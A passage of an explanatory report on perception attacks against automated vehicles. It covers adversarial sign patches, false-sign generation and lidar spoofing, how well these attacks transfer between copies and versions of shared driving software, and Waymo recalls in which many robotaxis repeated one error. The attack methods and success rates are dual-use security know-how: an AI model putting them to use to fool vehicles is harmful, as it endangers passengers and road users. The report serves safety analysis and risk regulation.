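# Fleet-wide failure from a single perception attack, and what it does to per-mile risk targets for automated vehicles

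## Shared perception software and per-mile risk targets

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does all the driving. Robotaxi companies already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Vehicles of one design run copies of the same software, so a flaw in that software is present in every vehicle, and a trick that exploits it can work on all of them. Safety targets for driving are usually rates, such as deaths per 100 million miles, and much of the reasoning about those rates assumes that vehicles fail independently, which is less plausible when they share software.

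### From sensor signal to driving decision

The perception stack is the set of sensors and software a vehicle uses to detect and classify what is around it. Most stacks use some mix of cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records a grid of brightness and colour values. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points, each with a distance. A radar does much the same with radio waves, and the change in the echo's frequency also gives the speed of the object that reflected it.

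A neural network, a program that learns from many examples instead of following hand-written rules, turns these raw signals into a list of objects such as pedestrians and stop signs. Each entry has a class, a position, a size and a confidence score. The software drops entries that score below a threshold, matches the rest from one moment to the next to estimate their speed and direction, and merges the results from different sensors.

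Once the perception software has listed the objects around the vehicle, a prediction step estimates where each will be over the next few seconds, a planning step picks a path and a speed, and a control step converts these into steering and braking. The planner works from the list, so if a cyclist is missing from it, the planned path leaves no room for one. Some vehicles also carry a stored map, which can compensate when a camera fails to detect a stop sign, but no map shows a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Some newer designs combine several of these steps in a single network, which changes where an error arises, but a false reading of the scene still leads to a wrong manoeuvre.

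A perception attack is a deliberate change to the scene or the sensor signal that makes the perception stack produce false output. The attacker does not need to break into the vehicle's computer or even touch the vehicle. One method is a patch, a printed pattern that causes the detector to miss or misname an object. A patch on the back of a parked lorry, for example, might cause the detector to miss the lorry. Attackers can also alter a sign. A few stickers may cause the software to classify a stop sign as a speed limit, even though a person can still read it easily. A third method is to spoof a signal by feeding false energy into the sensor without changing the scene, for example with laser light that a lidar records as reflections from an obstacle that does not exist. The vehicle may then brake hard in moving traffic for no reason. Designers face a tradeoff between phantoms and missed objects,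 because a higher detection threshold suppresses some phantoms but also loses some real objects.

### One program in many vehicles

Vehicles on the same software release run the same trained network, with identical weights. The company trains the network on its own computers before release, and the weights stay fixed on the road, so the same input produces the same output in every vehicle.

Companies and regulators rely on that sameness when they approve these systems. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes how the robotaxi company decides that a release is ready. Waymo approves a configuration: specified hardware and software on a specific vehicle platform for a specific use, such as ride-hailing. Evidence about the configuration then applies to every vehicle that has it. The EU's technical rules for approving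 fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 (European Commission, 2022), use a similar unit, the vehicle type. Vehicles belong to one type if they do not differ in the features that significantly influence the automated driving system's performance, or in that system's characteristics and design.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the newest international rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules bar automated driving systems from relying on self-modifying, real-time learning, according to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Such learning could in principle make the copies of the software diverge, as human drivers develop their own habits. Instead,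 the software changes when the manufacturer sends an update to the fleet.

A company may run two generations of hardware at once, or release an update to part of its fleet first, so copies of the perception software are identical within a configuration but only similar across configurations. When a vehicle records a collision, emergency manoeuvre or system failure, EU rules require the record to identify the software version on board at the time. Investigators who trace a crash to a perception error can therefore look up which other vehicles carry the same version.

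Shared software also lets engineers correct an error in every vehicle at once, while no human driver can pass on a lesson to a hundred thousand others overnight. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen write that using the same computer driver in every vehicle makes fleet-wide improvement possible but also allows a single cause to produce failures across the fleet.

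### How much risk is acceptable

Road-safety agencies mostly use a per-mile rate, the expected number of harmful events (here mostly deaths) divided by miles driven. The latest US figure comes from *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. The full-year figure for 2025 is better for annual calculations because the second half of a year tends to be deadlier. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths over about 3.3 trillion miles, or 1.10 per 100 million miles.

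Engineers who design components usually measure failure rates per hour rather than per mile. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one expected failure in a hundred million hours of operation. To get deaths per hour, multiply that rate by the chance that a failure kills someone, since a failed part may have a backup or may fail harmlessly.

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, and a footnote offers an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The European Commission based this value on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that its method leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the 2022 text but did not change the annex containing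 this figure.

Converting an hourly risk target to a per-mile one requires an average speed. At 25 miles per hour, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate for 2025. At 10 miles per hour it equals 1.0, about the current American rate. The same hourly target therefore allows more deaths per mile for a slow shuttle than for a car on a motorway.

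A per-mile risk target needs a comparison, and the usual one is positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than comparable human driving. Koopman and Widen trace the idea to a German government ethics commission, which said in 2017 that licensing automated systems was justifiable only if they promised at least some reduction in harm. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes the common calculation, which divides the number of incidents by the number of miles.

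A per-mile risk target depends heavily on which driving counts as "comparable". NHTSA estimates that in 2025 Rhode Island had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico had 1.59. Koopman and Widen point to a fivefold difference within Pennsylvania, between the state's turnpike and its most dangerous class of road. A robotaxi that keeps to slow, dry city streets could beat the national average and still do worse than human drivers on the same streets.

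There is also no agreement on how much safer than human drivers automated vehicles should be. Koopman and Widen cite one report that popularised a threshold of 10 per cent better than human drivers, and another study in which four to five times as safe was tolerable and a hundredfold improvement was the broadly acceptable goal. In its comments on the draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for stricter criteria than recent accident data would imply. According to UN News (2026), the 2026 UN regulation uses a competent human driver as its standard. This is a harder test than matching the average driver, because crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers.

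### From a rate to a yearly count

A rate becomes a number of deaths once it has miles or hours to multiply:

expected deaths per year = rate × distance (or time) per vehicle per year × number of vehicles

We can compare a fleet of 1,500 vehicles with a fleet of a million, assuming that each vehicle drives 50,000 miles a year (2,000 hours at an average of 25 miles per hour). The smaller number comes from the EU's small-series scheme, which has allowed driverless vehicles onto the EU market since 2022 with at most 1,500 registrations of one type a year. The European Commission began to lift that limit in 2026, starting with automated valet parking.

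| Fleet | Hours a year | Miles a year | Expected deaths at 10⁻⁷ per hour | Expected deaths at 1.10 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 vehicles | 3 million | 75 million | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 vehicles | 2 billion | 50 billion | 200 | 550 |

Both fleets in a column meet the same target. At the EU's indicative figure, the small fleet would average about three years between deaths, while the large one would average roughly four deaths a week. Koopman also argues that cheap automated travel is likely to increase driving, so total deaths could rise even if the vehicles were moderately safer than human-driven ones. He regards deaths per head of population as ultimately the better metric.

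Waymo predicts collisions per million miles from the collisions and near-collisions that have occurred in testing and past operation, along with simulated variants of them, and compares the result with a human benchmark. It assesses attacks under a separate cybersecurity criterion, weighing how feasible an attack is against how bad its consequences would be. It may also consider how likely anyone is to try the attack, where it has information on that. A perception attack that nobody has yet carried out would therefore add little or nothing to the predicted collision rate. It is less clear from the published criteria whether the cybersecurity review would cover such an attack, since one that uses a sticker on a sign, for example, involves no intrusion into any system.

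### Independence and common-mode failure

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. If a hundred people each toss a coin, the average number of heads is 50, nearly every trial gives close to 50, and the chance of a hundred heads is about one in 10³⁰. If one person tosses a coin and the other ninety-nine write down that result, the average is still 50, but every trial gives either a hundred heads or none, with equal probability.

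Vehicles can fail independently or together. Suppose two vehicles each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the same stop sign today. If the misses are independent, because one would come from a loose cable and the other from mud on a lens, the chance that both vehicles miss the sign is one in a million. If the only cause is an alteration to the sign that fools the software they share, and such an alteration is there one day in a thousand, the chance that both miss it is one in a thousand, although each vehicle's own chance is the same in both cases.

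A common-mode failure, also called a common-cause failure in engineering standards, occurs when several vehicles or components fail in the same way from one cause. Koopman and Widen list causes that don't involve an attacker, including a power cut that darkens traffic signals, an overloaded mobile network and a botched software update. They warn that such events, any of which could affect hundreds of cars at once, could invalidate forecasts that assume random, independent failures.

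Human drivers are much closer to the hundred separate coins. One is texting, another is tired, a third misjudges a gap, and none of these lapses makes the others more likely. Some hazards do affect many drivers at once. Black ice can put a dozen cars into the same barrier in a morning, fog causes pile-ups, and a missing stop sign endangers everyone who reaches the junction. But people respond differently to a shared hazard. A local might remember where the sign used to stand, and a nervous driver might slow down anyway. Copies of one program lack that variety, and they have the same flaw in every city where the fleet operates.

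Vehicles that share a flaw do not necessarily fail at the same time. A faulty update can reach every vehicle overnight, but an altered sign affects only the vehicles that pass it, and they do so at different speeds, at different angles and in different light. Researchers have to measure how often an attack that fools one vehicle also fools the next.

A million-vehicle fleet with around 200 unrelated deaths every year has the same expected annual toll as one with 100 deaths in an ordinary year and, one year in ten, another 1,000 from a single cause. Both average 200 deaths a year and have the same expected rate per mile and per hour, but few regulators would regard them as equally safe. A per-mile rate may therefore not tell us all we want to know when one cause can strike many vehicles.

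## How far one attack carries from vehicle to vehicle

An attack transfers when it succeeds against a model other than the one it was built on. How much transfer to expect between two vehicles depends on how closely related their perception stacks are. The second vehicle may run the same software as the first, an older or newer version, or a different maker's stack. Most published tests compare stacks from different makers or different academic networks. Very few test identical copies, although a fleet consists mainly of them.

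### Identical copies

Two vehicles on the same release have identical weights, so they get the same result from the same image, apart from tiny rounding differences that can arise when a chip adds numbers in a different order. Such a difference changes the outcome only if a score lies almost exactly on the detection threshold.

Two vehicles never record exactly the same image. Vehicles in different lanes film a sign from different angles, and a faster vehicle captures fewer frames as it approaches, with more motion blur. Cameras also vary slightly in manufacture, and calibration, which measures exactly where a camera sits and points, corrects only approximately for these differences. Lighting also changes through the day. An attack can therefore work on one pass and fail on the next, even with the same vehicle.

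Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, give some idea of how much this variation reduces an attack's success. They designed patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign and tested them on four networks that classify signs. Almost all the images that had fooled a network fooled it again on a second run. They then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and at slightly different angles. These photographs fooled the network for which the patches were built 78.3 per cent of the time. Angle made little difference, but success fell with distance, perhaps because the prints were so small. The tests did not involve a vehicle, and the networks only had to classify a sign in a cropped picture, which is easier than finding one in a street scene.

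Ma, Wang and colleagues tested their attack outdoors and at a more realistic scale in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Their method, DiffSign, produces pictures that most people take for a logo or graffiti but a detector classifies as a traffic sign. They filmed 60-centimetre posters from up to 30 metres away, with a camera set up like those of Baidu Apollo, an automated driving system. The false stop sign succeeded in 85.4 per cent of video frames in sunshine, 74.7 per cent under cloud and 47.8 per cent at night. A false 5 km/h speed limit succeeded in more than 96 per cent of frames in all three conditions, so darkness weakened one attack much more than the other.

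This variation does not make the vehicles' failures independent, because vehicles that pass a sign within the same hour share the light and usually the weather. If an attack works well in daylight and badly after dark, the failures cluster during the day. Many attack methods also adjust a pattern until it works across a range of simulated sizes, angles and brightness levels. A pattern that keeps working while one car approaches from 30 metres will probably also work despite the smaller differences between two cameras of the same type.

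### Successive versions of one stack

When a company retrains its network on new data, the weights change, and so do some of the network's errors. An attack pattern that imitates features any network would learn from pictures of traffic signs is more likely to survive the update than one that exploits quirks of a single set of weights.

The numbered versions of YOLO, a popular family of academic object detectors, are a rough stand-in for successive releases. Ma and colleagues tested attacks digitally by pasting them onto street photographs. A false stop sign they built on version 5 fooled version 3 in 92.8 per cent of cases, version 4 in 78.6 per cent and version 11 in 84.4 per cent. A false stop sign built on version 3 with an older method, which adjusts individual pixels, worked 98.6 per cent of the time on that version but only 0.9 per cent of the time on version 4, 0.5 per cent on version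 5 and 3.0 per cent on version 11.

A further experiment suggests why DiffSign carried over better to later versions of the detector. The researchers generated fake stop signs that each lacked one feature of a real one. Signs without the lettering still fooled the detector in 82 per cent of cases, although only 19 per cent of participants' answers identified them as stop signs. Signs without the shape fooled it in 62 per cent. The detector apparently relied heavily on shape and colour, which later versions would learn again from the same kind of picture. Ma and colleagues say, though, that the reasons for the strong transfer remain poorly understood.

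The YOLO comparison could understate or overstate how well an attack survives retraining. YOLO versions differ in design, whereas a company that retrains the same design on mostly the same data may leave more of a flaw in place. But a company that knows about an attack can add examples of it to the training data. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that this makes a network much stronger against known attacks, though the network may perform slightly worse in normal conditions. The paper also describes attack and defence as a game of cat and mouse, in which a new attack soon replaces one that a defence has stopped.

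Evidence from production cars is scarce and dates from 2020. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, describes an attack on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose cameras came from the supplier Mobileye. A small piece of black tape on a 35 mph sign caused the camera system to classify it as 85 mph. With adaptive cruise control on, the car then tried to accelerate to 85 mph. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, both models did this. The researcher at the wheel slowed the car, so nobody was hurt, and McAfee told Fortune (2020) that the problem was not a serious risk to motorists.

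Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* reports that the attack seemed to work only on one version of the Mobileye camera, EyeQ3, and failed on the latest version. Mobileye told McAfee that its more recent cameras dealt with such cases, but neither Mobileye nor Tesla had announced any plan to correct the older platform. The evidence covers only one altered sign and one step between versions, and the newer camera may have differed in its hardware as well as its training. Still, the case shows that a flaw can disappear from new vehicles and persist in old ones. An operator that updates every vehicle would do better, but only if the older hardware can run the new software.

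### Shared suppliers

The camera system fooled in the McAfee attack came from Mobileye, which supplied many car makers, though the attack made headlines as one on Tesla. More than 40 million vehicles then used Mobileye's camera system, according to Auto Connected Car News' *Black Tape Blocking Speed Signs Lets Tesla’s Break Speed Limits* (2020). *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera* (2021) described a related result with another Mobileye product, the 630 PRO, which issued a false notification when researchers projected a traffic sign from a drone.

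Not all of the 40 million vehicles with the supplier's cameras shared the weakness, since the tape did not fool the newest camera. The exposed group may still have been larger than Tesla's share of that market, because other makers may have bought the same generation of camera. A count of vehicles by brand would miss this group. A count by vehicle type, the unit that EU approval uses, might also miss it, since one supplier's camera can appear in several types. An investigator who finds a flaw in one maker's vehicles would need to ask the supplier which other vehicles use the component.

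Stored maps can limit the damage. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes a company's reply to McAfee that automated vehicles would not rely on sensing alone but would also use crowd-sourced maps. If the map already has the correct speed limit, the vehicle has a reason to reject a false one. However, crowd-sourced maps are less reliable when the contributing vehicles share software. A rule that accepts a new sign once several vehicles have reported it will filter out one-off mistakes, but ten vehicles running the same network may all report the same false sign.

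### A test on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) report what they describe as the first large-scale test of physical attacks on sign recognition in commercial cars. They presented the paper at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models, each from a different brand. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without identifying the four they tested, which they call C1 to C4. All four recognise signs to assist the driver and show the result on a display.

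C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers chose three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers, all of which had transferred between models in earlier physical tests. None of the methods had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original authors. They applied each method to two public detectors, which stood in for the cars' unknown software. This produced six altered versions of each sign and 30 combinations of car and altered sign, and they drove each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

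In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

| Car and sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Car keeps a sign stored after it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
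| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle. The two methods that fooled C2 had published rates of 18.9 and 46.1 per cent, but neither hid the speed limit sign from that car. Wang and colleagues suspect that the maker may tune detection differently for different signs, but they could not inspect the system to check.

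Three of the four cars resisted every attack, and on the fourth, two of six stop-sign designs worked every time, so the average of 6.67 per cent describes none of them. An attacker can test several designs and keep the one that works, which makes the best result against a given stack a better guide to the danger than the mean. By that measure, one of the four car models was vulnerable to at least one of three older methods. Testing more methods might reveal weaknesses in the others.

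The researchers had only one car of each model and drove it at 5 mph, the speed limit on their rooftop car park. They tested on sunny afternoons and kept the light within a narrow range. They ran each combination only three times, so an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The 28 failing combinations failed in all 84 runs, which implies an average success rate below about 4 per cent in those conditions, if the runs are independent. One or two of the combinations could still succeed much more often than that.

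Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. The estimate seems generous because it counts every vehicle sold by the five candidate brands, although one of them was not tested, and treats all models from a brand as if they used the same system.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

During the tests, Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it should have been out of view. To investigate, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking holds a detection for about three seconds at most, so the three cars were using a different mechanism, which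 the researchers call spatial memorization. The system stores a sign's type and position until the vehicle has passed that position, however long that takes.

An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed all the way along the approach. If the car detects the sign clearly even once, it stores the sign and the attack fails. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach contains *m* moments, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each moment with probability *f₁*, *f₂* and so on up to *fₘ*. Wang and colleagues then calculate:

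chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With a 50 per cent chance of success at each of five moments, an attack that hides a sign from a car with spatial memorization works 3 per cent of the time, and one that fakes a sign works 97 per cent of the time. Earlier papers averaged over frames or distances, so they would have reported both attacks as 50 per cent effective. An attack that fails throughout the first half of the approach and succeeds throughout the second also averages 50 per cent, but it never hides a sign from such a car and always makes a false one appear.

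The researchers rechecked the three hiding methods with this formula on the academic networks the methods had been designed to fool. Accounting for spatial memorization lowered their average success rates from 56.8, 87.1 and 47.5 per cent to 6.6, 45.1 and 5.2 per cent. When the team moved the attacks to six other academic detectors, the same adjustment lowered the average from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent, close to the result on the real cars. One of the methods has a version that creates false stop signs. Against the six detectors it reached 64.2 per cent by the new measure, about five times the figure for its hiding counterpart.

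The product formula assumes that success at one moment is independent of success at the next, but the same patch in the same light probably succeeds or fails at many moments together. If the moments were perfectly correlated, a 50 per cent chance at each would hide the sign on half of all approaches, whereas the formula gives 3 per cent. The formula may therefore understate how effective hiding attacks are.

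The low speed of the car-park test probably also made it harder for the attacker. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, roughly the distance from which the runs started. At 35 mph it takes about three. If a car needs one second to store a sign, the slow approach gives it about 22 chances and the fast one three. An attack that hides the sign with 90 per cent probability in each second would then succeed on about 10 per cent of slow approaches and 73 per cent of fast ones. Real attacks may lose some of this advantage at higher speeds because motion blurs the pattern.

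Spatial memorization cannot fully explain the weak transfer, because all six altered stop signs failed on C1, which does not have it, and two worked on C2, which does. Differences between the commercial networks and the public ones used in their place must account for part of the result.

### False signs transfer better

The mechanism that protects a car against hidden signs should make false signs more dangerous, and a later test on production cars fits that prediction. Ma and colleagues tested their false signs on the sign-recognition systems of cars from two leading brands. They drove each car past the sign ten times per scenario, with the sign either straight ahead or off to the side, and moved the car away between runs to clear any stored detection. The cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning, in 97 per cent of runs.

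This result qualifies any general claim that attacks transfer poorly between makers, because an attack built on a public detector worked on two commercial systems that its designers could not inspect. Two cars is a small sample, though, and the researchers tested them only in the afternoon sun. They did not name the brands, so we can't tell whether the two cars share a supplier or whether either appeared in Wang and colleagues' study. The two studies are compatible if attacks that hide signs transfer badly and attacks that create false signs transfer well.

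A false speed limit on a dashboard also may not cause a crash. Curran and colleagues complain that researchers seldom show whether a successful perception attack makes a vehicle do anything dangerous. Ma and colleagues tested this in simulation. Their false stop sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten trials, while three older attacks caused none. They attribute the difference to the detector recognising the older patterns only at short distance, which left the vehicle too little time to react.

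Attacks generally transfer better between academic networks than to commercial cars. In Ma and colleagues' outdoor test, the false stop sign built on YOLO version 5 fooled six other detectors in 64 to 100 per cent of frames. Ji and colleagues found lower rates for their edge patches, 43 to 52 per cent on three other networks, compared with 78.3 per cent on the network the patches were built for. Academic networks have a lot in common. For the speed-limit sign, for example, Ma and colleagues trained the source and target networks on the same public dataset. Car makers train on their own recordings, and their systems apply further steps, such as spatial memorization, to the network's output.

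The percentages also measure different things. Ma and colleagues count video frames in their outdoor test and whole passes in their test on cars, Ji and colleagues count photographs, and Wang and colleagues count approaches in which the car's display was wrong. Curran and colleagues argue that success measures vary too much across sensor-attack studies for comparison to be possible. That goes too far for studies that report several measures, as Wang and colleagues do, but the variation is a good reason not to compare 97 per cent and 6.67 per cent directly.

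Driving systems built on vision-language models, networks trained on images and text together, could change how attacks transfer between makers. Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so several makers may adapt the same one. Their systems might then have the same weaknesses, much as cars with the same supplier's camera did in 2020. The tests on production cars concerned sign recognition in driver-assistance systems, so they do not settle this question.

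### Lidar spoofing

Lidar spoofing corrupts the measurement before any network processes it, so whether an attack transfers to another vehicle depends mainly on the type of sensor. Vehicles with different software can make the same error if they carry the same lidar.

Lidar measures distance by timing echoes, so a false echo that arrives 67 nanoseconds after the true one would place an object 10 metres too far away. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which presents a lidar chip designed to resist attack, explains that a basic sensor cannot distinguish its own echo from any other light that arrives while the receiver is open. In one method, called high-frequency spoofing, the attacker floods the receiver with rapid laser pulses that hide the real echoes, which can make a pedestrian vanish from the point cloud.

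Newer sensors are harder to spoof. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) lists two features that help: random variation in pulse timing and a "fingerprint" that marks each pulse as the sensor's own. Designers introduced both to stop lidars on neighbouring vehicles from interfering with one another. The protection is incomplete, because adaptive versions of high-frequency spoofing still work against lidars that use timing fingerprints, according to the paper on the resistant chip. An attack that succeeds on an older sensor may therefore need changes to work on a newer one, and it is unclear how much the success rate falls between generations.

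Attacks seem to transfer better between software packages. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack on localization, the process of working out a vehicle's position by matching lidar scans. In real-world experiments, the attack caused errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular localization algorithms. The paper also presents a score for how vulnerable scan matching is to spoofing, and this score correlated strongly with the results across localization methods. A company that writes its own localization software may therefore share a weakness with competitors whose software matches scans in similar ways.

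Lidar spoofing is nevertheless a poor way to reach many vehicles. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that the attacker has to aim precisely, synchronise the pulses with the lidar's scan and keep this up while the target moves. The attacker therefore has to target each vehicle in turn, whereas a patch left on a sign can affect every vehicle that passes, with nobody present. The same paper notes that physical objects designed to deceive lidar networks depend on the network's architecture, as camera patches often do.

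The paper is mainly about malware inside the lidar, which an attacker activates remotely with a modulated signal. Such malware could remove some of the limits on spoofing and might affect every sensor that carries it. However, the attacker would first have to compromise the sensors, perhaps during manufacture, which goes beyond a perception attack that changes only the scene or signal. Vehicles that compare camera and lidar data would also be harder to attack, unless the attacker can deceive both.

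### Repetition within one fleet

No published test found so far has sent many vehicles with the same software past the same altered sign, probably partly because such tests are hard to run. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car model to test 14 signs three times each. They calculated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

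McAfee's work on the Model S and the Model X comes closest to a fleet test. The cars had different bodies, and so probably slightly different camera positions, but they used the same camera system and made the same mistake. The remaining evidence comes from repeated runs of individual cars. C2 missed two of the altered stop signs on all three runs, and the two cars in Ma and colleagues' study displayed false signs on nearly every run.

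Researchers have measured weak transfer between makers for attacks that hide signs, and strong transfer for attacks that create false ones, though the latter result comes from just two cars. That an attack would repeat reliably across a single fleet is an inference from the fixed weights and these repeated passes. It is reasonable because two cars of the same model on the same software should differ little more than two passes by one car. A test with even twenty vehicles would be much better evidence, and a fleet operator could easily run one.

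The inference holds even if an attack works only some of the time. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 37 per cent. If 200 vehicles with the same software pass an altered stop sign in a day, and each has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, about 74 would miss it unless a stored map told them to stop. If each vehicle instead had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the sign, the same traffic would produce one miss every five days on average.

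## Faults that many robotaxis have shared

Robotaxis with the same software have repeated one another's errors in ordinary traffic, sometimes within minutes and sometimes in several cities. These events resemble the missing fleet test. All the cases below involve Waymo, whose reports give dates and vehicle counts, but other companies' fleets may have such faults too.

When a US manufacturer recalls a vehicle over a safety defect, it files a report with NHTSA. Robotaxi recalls seldom require a trip to a garage. Waymo owns its cars and has usually updated or restricted them before filing, so the report serves mainly as a public record. The recall total includes every vehicle that carried the faulty software, although only a few may have made the error.

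The number of Waymo cars covered by a single software recall has grown with the fleet. A recall filed in February 2024 covered 444 cars, and one in June 2024 covered 672 because the software could fail to avoid poles (NHTSA, 2024). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212, and a filing from July 2026 lists 3,871. A single software fault can now affect almost nine times as many cars as it could two and a half years earlier.

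### Two collisions with one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a center turn lane, at an angle that left part of the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and struck the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Neither car had riders, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

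Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to the software's prediction of where the pickup would go. The pickup stayed at a constant angle to the truck instead of following behind it as a towed vehicle normally does.

This is the closest accidental counterpart to an altered sign, because one object in an unusual state caused the same error in two copies of a program. The match is imperfect because the error arose in prediction rather than perception, and the object was moving through the city rather than fixed at a junction.

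Waymo told Arizona police about the collisions the same day and NHTSA four days later. It began installing a fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January, 32 days after them. The company judged the interim risk to be low because its cars would very rarely meet a vehicle towed in this way. That is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker who knew of such a fault could cause these encounters often.

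The two collisions also show how a shared cause distorts a rate. Waymo had driven just over 10 million driverless miles by February 2024, so two collisions of this type is roughly one per five million miles. But one tow truck caused both, and on a different route it might have caused none, or five, so they count as one event when estimating how often such encounters happen. The filings also don't show how many other Waymo cars passed the truck without touching it, so we can't tell how reliably the fault appeared.

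### The same error at many school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm for children getting on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened. The software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, which suggests that such faults are hard to find by testing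 each part separately.

The flawed release ran in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after finding a media report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company decided on 30 October to issue an urgent update and installed it between 5 and 17 November, so the last car received it 56 days after the first known event.

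Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions that it linked to the fault. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Both figures could be correct, since some passings may have had other causes or not led to a citation.

These failures were scattered over weeks and across at least two states, because any of the 3,067 cars could make the error wherever it met a bus in the wrong circumstances. Removing one object would have ended the danger in Phoenix, but ending this one required either new software or keeping the cars away from school buses.

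The update did not stop the cars from passing stopped school buses either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, describes a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, so the error was not unique to automation. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further passing in Austin on 25 March.

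In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The danger may therefore last beyond the repair date in a recall report, which is the date the company changed the software.

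### Construction zones and a flooded road

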